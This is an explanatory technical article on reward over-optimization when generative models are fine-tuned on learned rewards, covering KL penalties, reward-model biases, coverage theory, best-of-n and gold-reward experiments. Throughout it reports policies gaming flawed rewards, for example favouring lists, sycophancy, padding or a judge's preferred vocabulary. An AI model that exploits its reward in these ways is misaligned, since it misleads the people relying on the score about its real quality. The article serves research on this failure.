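# Reward over-optimization when fine-tuning generative models on imperfect learned rewards, and how it depends on reward noise

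## Fine-tuning a generative model on a learned reward

Reward over-optimization is a failure that arises when developers tune a generative model to score well on a learned estimate of quality. Past some point, the estimate keeps rising while the quality itself stalls or falls (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). Researchers call the learned estimate the proxy reward and the true quality the gold reward. The training procedure is much the same for chatbots, image generators and recommender systems.

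### The policy and its starting point

A policy is a rule that takes a context and gives a probability to each possible output. A film recommender, for example, takes the list of films a viewer has watched and gives every film in the catalogue a probability of being suggested next. The term is older than generative models, and *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) defines it the same way, with an advert on a web page as one example of an output. For a chatbot, the context is the prompt and the output is the whole reply. The reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time.

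Recommender systems have recently adopted the same design as chatbots. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) describes systems in which each item has an identifier made of three codes, each with 256 possible values, and a language model generates the identifier of the user's next item one code at a time.

Training has also settled into two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate logged users by raising the probability of whatever they chose next. In the second, it learns to score well on a reward. Chen and colleagues list systems at Kuaishou, Taobao, JD and Pinterest that add this second stage. Chatbot training has more stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the work after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.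 Learned rewards matter most in preference tuning, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply.

The reference policy is the model before reward fine-tuning. Training starts from this policy, and developers measure how far the model moves from it.

### Ratings, comparisons and the reward model

The recommender learns from a log in which each row holds a context, the output that some system chose, and a numerical score for that output. For example, a row might record that a viewer who had watched *Alien* and *Blade Runner* was recommended *Solaris* and gave it four stars. The system that chose the outputs, called the logging policy, may be an older recommender or a mixture of several. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) treats this policy as unknown, because production systems are usually too complicated for anyone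 to reconstruct the probability with which they chose each output.

A recommendation log has no ratings for films that were never recommended. In MovieLens 1M, a standard public dataset, 6,040 users rated an average of about 166 films each out of 3,706, so the average user's row is more than 95% blank. In the Amazon Books data that Chidambaram and colleagues also use, the average is 14 books out of 695,762. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes one old approach, which is to fit a regression to the existing ratings and use it to predict the missing ones. That regression is a reward model, a network that takes a context and an output and returns a number for how good the output is.

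Chatbot developers mostly work from comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give text consistent absolute scores, and asked them to pick the best of several texts instead. The simplest comparison is a preference pair, which consists of one context with a preferred and a rejected output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the user prefers the second answer.

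Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a hidden score r and says

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. These probabilities allow for disagreement between judges, which can be substantial. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

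To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average over all recorded pairs of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to a given prompt doesn't change it, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

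### KL divergence

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to push the policy toward whatever scores highest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for holding back, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference, and the usual measure of the move is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

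KL(π, ref) = sum over outputs y of π(y) · log(π(y) / ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the new policy's probability for y in a fixed context, and ref(y) is the reference policy's. Using natural logarithms gives a result in nats.

Suppose the catalogue has three films, A, B and C, and for one viewer the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new policy gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Film A's probability has halved, so it contributes 0.3 × log(0.5) = −0.208. Film B's is unchanged, so it contributes nothing. Film C's has quadrupled, so it contributes 0.4 × log(4) = 0.555. The divergence is the sum, 0.347 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.277, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It averages over the new policy's outputs, so it grows large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference rarely produced. Recommending C every time would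 give a divergence of log(10), or 2.30 nats, the maximum for any policy over these three films.

The KL divergence can be much larger for text, because the log-ratios of successive tokens add up. Ziegler and colleagues let one of their models reach a divergence of 10 nats from its reference on continuations of about 24 tokens. At that divergence, the model's outputs were on average (geometric mean) about 22,000 times as probable after tuning as before.

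### The objective and its solution

Reward and penalty combine into one quantity to maximise:

J(π) = expected reward under π − β · KL(π, ref).

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, where human judges rated only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent.

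This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. First write both parts as a single sum, with one context held fixed:

J(π) = sum of π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

sum of π(y) · [log(π(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

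sum of π(y) · log( π(y) / [ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper set of probabilities,

target(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the expression to minimise becomes KL(π, target) − log Z. The total Z depends on the reference and the rewards but not on π, so the choice of policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore the target itself: take the reference probability, multiply by exp(r/β), and normalise.

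The paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. As in any Bayesian update, an output with zero prior probability keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward in a context changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the solution, because the constant cancels in the formula's normalisation. Fitting a reward model to comparisons leaves only this constant undetermined, so the ambiguity does not affect the solution.

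Suppose the three films have learned rewards of 3, 4 and 5 stars. With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(3) = 20.1, exp(4) = 54.6 and exp(5) = 148.4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 12.1, 16.4 and 14.8, and dividing each of these by their total, 43.3, gives the fourth column below. With β = 0.25, each extra star multiplies an output's weight by exp(4), about 55, instead of 2.7.

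| | Reference | Learned reward | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.60 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Film B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| Film C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
| Expected learned reward | 3.50 | | 4.06 | 4.94 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 the most likely suggestion is B, because C's extra star does not quite offset its low probability under the reference. At β = 0.25 the reference has little effect.

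So far, we have assumed that the learned rewards are correct. Suppose instead that the five stars for C are a mistake and this viewer would give it 3.2, while the other two scores are right. The expected true rating is 3.32 under the reference, rises to 3.45 at β = 1, and drops to 3.24 at β = 0.25, while the expected learned score rises throughout. This is over-optimization, and it happens even though the optimization is exact.

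Real training often stops short of the exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal policy in one artificial task, and found that the trained policy was still significantly different after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap. In recommendation the gap can be larger. Chen and colleagues report that published systems which keep a KL penalty set β to 0.001, with a reward of 1 when a generated item matches the one the user chose next. With these values, a difference of 0.005 in expected reward changes the relative probability of two items by a factor of about 150 in the exact solution, which would leave most users with very few possible suggestions. Chen and colleagues measured a milder effect on one dataset after a single pass of training. The entropy of the model's suggestions, a measure of their spread, fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats,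 roughly equivalent to going from 400 equally likely items to 22. So β determines the policy that training moves towards, but the result also depends a good deal on the number of training steps.

### Three routes to the same target

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples new outputs from the policy during training, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability toward those that score well after the KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on recorded preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It solves the optimal-policy formula for the reward, r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the Z terms cancel. Exponential reweighting trains the model to imitate logged outputs but multiplies each output's contribution by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward the user actually gave.

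The temperature λ in the last method plays the same role as β. Outputs appear in the log as often as the logging policy chose them, so weighting each one by exp(r/λ) trains the model to match the logging policy's probability times exp(r/λ), normalised. This is the same solution, with the logging policy as the reference. Chidambaram and colleagues derive it from essentially the same penalised objective. For a recommender trained to imitate the same log, the two references are initially close. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that PPO and DPO also share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how people choose.

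The methods share a formula but differ in where r comes from and which outputs it covers. In PPO, r is a network's prediction for the policy's own outputs, including films that no viewer in the log rated. In DPO, r is implicit in human preferences on a fixed set of pairs. In reweighting, r is an observed rating of an output that someone received. DPO can also depend on a network's predictions, however. Ratings logs contain no ready-made pairs, so when Chidambaram and colleagues ran DPO on film and book data, they had the policy generate two suggestions and a reward model pick the winner.

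## Why reward models fail on outputs the data does not cover

Developers usually test a reward model on ratings or comparisons held out from training. A low error on this data shows that the model can predict more data of the same kind. But fine-tuning moves the policy toward whatever outputs score highest, and these may be unlike anything in the data. Liu and colleagues write true quality as the learned score plus an error, and point out that the important error is the one on the outputs that optimization selects. This error can be large even when the average error over the recorded comparisons is small.

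### Thin and selective logs

In recommendation, reward models fail partly because ratings are scarce. MovieLens 1M has about 270 ratings per film, but Amazon Books has only about 17 per book. Single ratings in the Amazon data have a standard deviation of about 1.1 stars, so an average of 17 ratings has a standard error of about 0.26 stars. That is fairly accurate for any one book, but the error is larger when a recommender picks the book with the highest average. If it picks from 1,000 books that all deserve 3.5 stars and have 17 ratings each, the highest average will be about 0.85 stars too high, assuming roughly normal errors.

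More ratings would shrink this error, but they wouldn't remove the bias that comes from who does the rating. People mostly rate things that a system showed them and that they then chose. For example, a horror film might have 1,000 potential viewers, of whom 100 are horror fans who would give it five stars and 900 would give it two. If half of the fans and ten of the others watch and rate it, the average recorded rating is 4.5 stars, while the average over all 1,000 viewers would be 2.3. A reward model with no information about who the fans are will predict about 4.5. It will also do well on held-out ratings, because those come mostly from fans too. Chidambaram and colleagues expect that users generally like unrated items less than the ones they rated.

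The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each rating by the probability that it would enter the log. In the example, each fan's rating counts for two viewers and each of the other ten ratings counts for 90, which brings the average back to 2.3. But if one of those ten people gives five stars by mistake, the estimate rises by 0.27 stars. The method also requires the logging policy's probabilities, which developers usually don't have. Chidambaram and colleagues reject it for both reasons.

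### Shortcuts in comparisons

A reward model trained on text comparisons can also learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies what annotators prefer. Suppose annotators like replies that correct an earlier mistake, and most of those replies begin with an apology. The model can lower its loss by rewarding the apology. This also works on held-out pairs, where apologies and corrections still occur together, but a policy trained on this reward can learn to apologise without correcting anything.

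Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such regularities in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a mixture of preference datasets behind many open reward models. When only one of the two replies was formatted as a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with no other information would therefore add log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, for a list. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.64/0.1), or about 600. Annotators preferred lists by only about two to one, but the policy almost always produces one, even for questions where annotators would have wanted prose.

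Training on a learned reward can similarly make replies longer and more sycophantic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight skew toward long replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that agreement with the user becomes more common after training when agreeing replies are over-represented among the base policy's high-scoring outputs.

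A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a reward model uses a feature such as length, since longer replies may simply be better. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs per feature and three human judges per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed on more than half of the pairs. They disagreed least on lists, at about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

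On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. This difference in sign seems more important than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences. All four reward models in the test learned from the same Skywork data, so they are not independent evidence about reward models in general.

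Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark, and found a bias against expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. This bias seems to depend on the training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training a reward model on comparisons in which the preferred replies contained more hedges raised the correlation between its preferences and hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. The paper suggests this may be why the model still preferred the harmful reply in 9.5% of test pairs, since the harmful replies contained more hedges.

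Developers have known for years that reward models favor long answers, but their corrections can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems by pairing a wrong answer with a correct one, and the correct answer was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but picked the padded ones at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this bias, often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result for two other corrections, which reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model that ignores length loses information.

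Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases by finding the direction in a reward model's last layer that separates, say, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracting it before computing the score. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer order without a significant loss of benchmark accuracy, but the biases toward flattery and particular models' writing styles mostly remained.

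### Coverage

Even a reward model without shortcuts can become less reliable during fine-tuning, because the policy changes and the reward model does not. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to prevent this by feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updating the reward model's final layers throughout training. This raised win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%. But each new training pair consists of the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest, with no new human judgment, so if the model has ranked a bad reply first, the update will reinforce the mistake.

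Theorists describe how far the policy has moved from the data in terms of coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define two versions, assuming that the recorded outputs come from the reference policy. Global coverage holds with constant C_glo if, for every policy π,

max over x and y of π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo,

where x ranges over contexts that can occur and y over outputs. Local coverage, or KL-ball coverage, asks for less. It considers only policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most some value ε:

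max over x and y of π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ≤ C_ε, for every π with KL(π, ref) ≤ ε.

In the three-film example, C_glo is 10, because the reference gave film C a probability of 0.1 and a policy could recommend it every time. Amazon Books has 695,762 items, so its C_glo is at least 695,762, even if the reference spreads its probability evenly. For long texts, C_glo is far larger.

The ratio matters because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. Let e(y) be the error on output y in a fixed context. Then

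sum of π(y) · e(y)² = sum of ref(y) · [π(y) / ref(y)] · e(y)² ≤ C · sum of ref(y) · e(y)².

The last sum is the mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, which a held-out test can estimate. If this error is 0.01 and the ratio never exceeds 4, the error on the new policy's outputs is at most 0.04. Song and colleagues extend this argument to the whole objective. A policy trained on a reward model with bounded scores falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times C_ε times the square root of the held-out error.

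A limit on KL divergence might seem to take care of the ratio, but it does so only weakly. Suppose the reference policy produces some strange reply with probability 10⁻¹². A new policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log(0.99) = 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.220 nats.

This KL is less than the 0.347 nats of the new film policy in the earlier example, but the ratio here is ten billion, while the largest ratio there was 4. According to Song and colleagues, the ratio can generally be as large as about exp(KL / π(y)), so it can be enormous for outputs that the new policy rarely produces.

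Suppose also that the reward model scores the strange reply three points too high. This adds 9 × 10⁻¹² to the mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, far too little for any held-out test to detect, but 0.09 on the new policy's outputs.

A reply that appears 1% of the time does limited damage, but the KL divergences in text training allow much more damage. At 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their models, half of the policy's outputs could be of a kind the reference produces about once in two billion samples, so a preference dataset is unlikely to contain any. Song and colleagues prove that training on a reward model with scores between −R and R keeps the divergence below 2R/β, but with R = 5 and β = 0.05 this limit is 200 nats. They also use the two coverage conditions to distinguish DPO, which needs the global condition, from methods like PPO that sample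 from the policy during training.

### A recommender's reward model against simple averages

Chidambaram and colleagues tested a reward model directly. Their base recommender was HSTU, a transformer that predicts the next item a user will choose. On top of it they added a shallow reward head, a small network that predicts the user's rating of the item just chosen, and trained the two together. They compared the reward head with three simple averages: the user's past ratings, the item's ratings across users, and all ratings. Lower numbers are better.

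| Dataset | Error | User mean | Item mean | Global mean | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Squared | 1.0784 | 0.9179 | 1.2394 | 1.2166 |
| | Absolute | 0.8232 | 0.7619 | 0.9268 | 0.8680 |
| MovieLens 20M | Squared | 0.9550 | 0.8898 | 1.0939 | 0.8963 |
| | Absolute | 0.7588 | 0.7320 | 0.8423 | 0.7307 |
| Amazon Books | Squared | 1.1578 | 0.7290 | 1.1868 | 1.1067 |
| | Absolute | 0.7411 | 0.5651 | 0.8636 | 0.8140 |
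| Netflix | Squared | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.568 | 2.486 |
| | Absolute | 2.112 | 2.442 | 2.451 | 1.916 |

On MovieLens 1M, the reward model's squared error was only 2% lower than that of predicting the same number for everyone, while the item mean's was 26% lower. On Amazon Books, the reward model's error was 7% lower and the item mean's was 39% lower. On MovieLens 20M, the two predictors had nearly the same error.

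The reward model had the lowest error in two comparisons, absolute error on MovieLens 20M (by 0.0013) and on Netflix. The paper's text says the model had the lowest squared error on Netflix, rather than the lowest absolute error, but the user mean's squared error was lower. The text also describes the model's best results as comparable to those of the item mean, though its absolute error on Netflix was 22% lower.

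The Netflix figures have a more serious problem. For any set of predictions, the mean absolute error cannot exceed the square root of the mean squared error. Yet the item mean has an absolute error of 2.442 and a squared error of 2.568, whose square root is 1.60. Either the two rows use different scales or at least one of them is wrong, so they are hard to use as evidence in either direction.

The results on the public datasets show that this reward model was weak, but the table can't establish the paper's broader conclusion that reward models fail catastrophically in generative recommendation. A model with one adjustable number per film could reproduce the item mean exactly. This reward model did clearly worse than the item mean on MovieLens 1M, where films have hundreds of ratings on average, which suggests a problem with the reward head or its training more than a limit of the data. A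 fair test of reward models in general would include a strong rating predictor.

The test is also little guide to how the reward model does on items that users never rated, because its ratings come from items that users chose. The paper's explanation, that the reward model extrapolates badly to the rest of the catalogue, may well be right, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from the policies trained on this reward model, most of which gained in learned score while their recommendations got worse.

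### Language reward models and their benchmarks

Reward models for text have an important advantage over HSTU because they start from a network already trained on a great deal of text, and a new reply shares words, facts and reasoning with text the network was trained on. HSTU learns about items only from users' behaviour, so it has very little information about a book that few people have chosen. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better where reward models generalise well.

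*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found signs that this earlier knowledge carries over. In its mathematics tests, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, whose base model is strong at mathematics, beat models ten times the size built on Llama 3.1. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most of its categories the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but scored 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

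They also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling. They drew 16 replies to each prompt from one policy and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the chosen replies. Coverage is a likely reason the correlation is so high. A reply must appear among the 16 draws to be chosen, so the ratio of its probability under best-of-16 sampling to its probability under the reference is at most 16.

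PPO has no such limit, and the benchmark was much less informative for it. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same model family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, the resulting policies were significantly worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

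*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 to the three replies that a policy usually writes, and zero to gibberish that it never writes, the order may be perfect, but the policy receives almost no signal about which of its replies is best. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The variance depends on what the policy writes, so a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. Low variance leads to slow learning rather than over-optimization, since the learned score hardly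 rises either.

Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in whether training on them makes a policy collapse. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two replies. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, and each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

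The difference may come from the reasons behind the reward models' choices. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues propose a stricter score that counts a choice as correct only if the reasons also match. This score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

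These correlations rest on very few reward models, and the collapsed run strongly affects them. For the six other reward models whose policies the paper scores in detail, its tables give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the stricter score may partly measure agreement with Gemini. Ordinary accuracy seems somewhat useful for choosing among reward models that work, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure.

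## How over-optimization is defined and measured

Developers can detect over-optimization only by tracking a second measure of quality that is not used in training. The test in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) is whether the expected proxy reward rises while the expected gold reward falls from one point in training to the next.

By this test, over-optimization starts at the peak of the gold reward. In the three-film example, the reward model gave film C five stars when the viewer would have given it 3.2. As the KL coefficient β falls, the expected true rating rises from 3.32 under the reference policy to a peak of 3.45 at β ≈ 0.84, then declines. It doesn't drop below the reference policy's 3.32 until β ≈ 0.36.

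In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count optimization as reward hacking only when the trained policy gets less true reward than the policy it started from, a threshold that comes after the peak in true reward. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the original policy's outputs, which excludes training on a proxy that was uncorrelated from the start. The peak matters for deciding when to stop training, and the later threshold for deciding whether to use the trained policy at all.

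### Similar failures

A reward model overfits when it predicts its training comparisons better than new comparisons from the same source. A test on held-out comparisons detects this before policy training. A reward model that passes the test can still be over-optimized, because fine-tuning shifts the policy toward outputs unlike those tested.

A proxy can also overstate quality without doing harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which ranks all outputs correctly. A proxy that doubles every true difference is also harmless in this sense. The measured gain is twice the real one, but optimizing the proxy has the same effect as optimizing the true reward with half the β. So showing over-optimization requires a fall in the gold curve, not just a widening gap between the two curves.

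Reward hacking in the wider sense means exploiting a flaw in the score, whether or not overall quality falls. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a model's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, while its precision at finding defects, the actual task, stayed the same. In *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robot policies trained on visual rewards, the success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. A test that looks only for a drop in the gold score would miss both cases. It can also miss what Lambert calls qualitative degradation, in which a chatbot comes to feel verbose or rigid although no measurement has got worse.

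### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

The simplest way to study over-optimization is best-of-n sampling, which requires no policy training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means more optimization.

Its KL divergence from the reference follows from a short calculation. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

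KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, long used as an exact result, is only an upper bound. The calculation treats u as continuous, which fails when single outputs have substantial probability. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long replies usually meet this condition, but a recommender that gives its top item a probability of 1% already fails it at n = 10.

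*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the expected gold reward can change as n grows: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. These are the only possible shapes for best-of-n if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. The paper's theorem omits this condition and assumes only that the gold reward is bounded and non-negative, which is not enough. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and for those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Its expected value is then 0.51 for a single draw, 0.08 for best-of-5, 0.90 for best-of-1,000 and almost zero for best-of-100,000, so it falls, rises and falls again.

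### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring the gold reward with people is expensive, because each point on the curve needs many fresh judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to simulate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

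Gao and colleagues used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to generate pairs of replies to the same prompts. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

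One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a reply about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt can vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

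With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the average gold reward of the initial policy set to zero, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how much the proxy's errors later reduce it.

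For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the peak heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| d where the gain is back to zero | a/b | exp(a/b) |
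| KL at that point, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(One figure caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b), the position of the best-of-n peak, as the maximum score.) The last row connects the two definitions of failure. On these curves, a policy trained by reinforcement learning becomes worse than the model it started from only after its KL divergence passes 7.4 times the value at the peak.

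Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported. They chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. Neither curve fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily.

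Larger reward models delayed the decline in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because b appears in an exponent, even a small decrease in b can greatly increase the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.33 makes it 2.9 times as large. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

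The curve can also be used to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay constant, the total gain is d · (a − b·log d + b·log k). More rounds reduce the loss from the b term but leave a unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because each round then covers a distance near zero, where the curve is wrong.

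### Too few comparisons and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them hardly improved the gold reward. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Repeating the data didn't help, as four passes over 2,000 comparisons still gave a loss of 0.684. Larger reward models did not need much less data to do noticeably better than chance, though Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

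Gao and colleagues also trained policies with various KL penalties. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

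Early stopping can still help a lot. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot policy on a learned reward, its true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a KL penalty and rose to 16.8 with the best one they tried. This fits the finding of Gao and colleagues, since the unpenalized run may have reached an equally good policy before its true reward declined.

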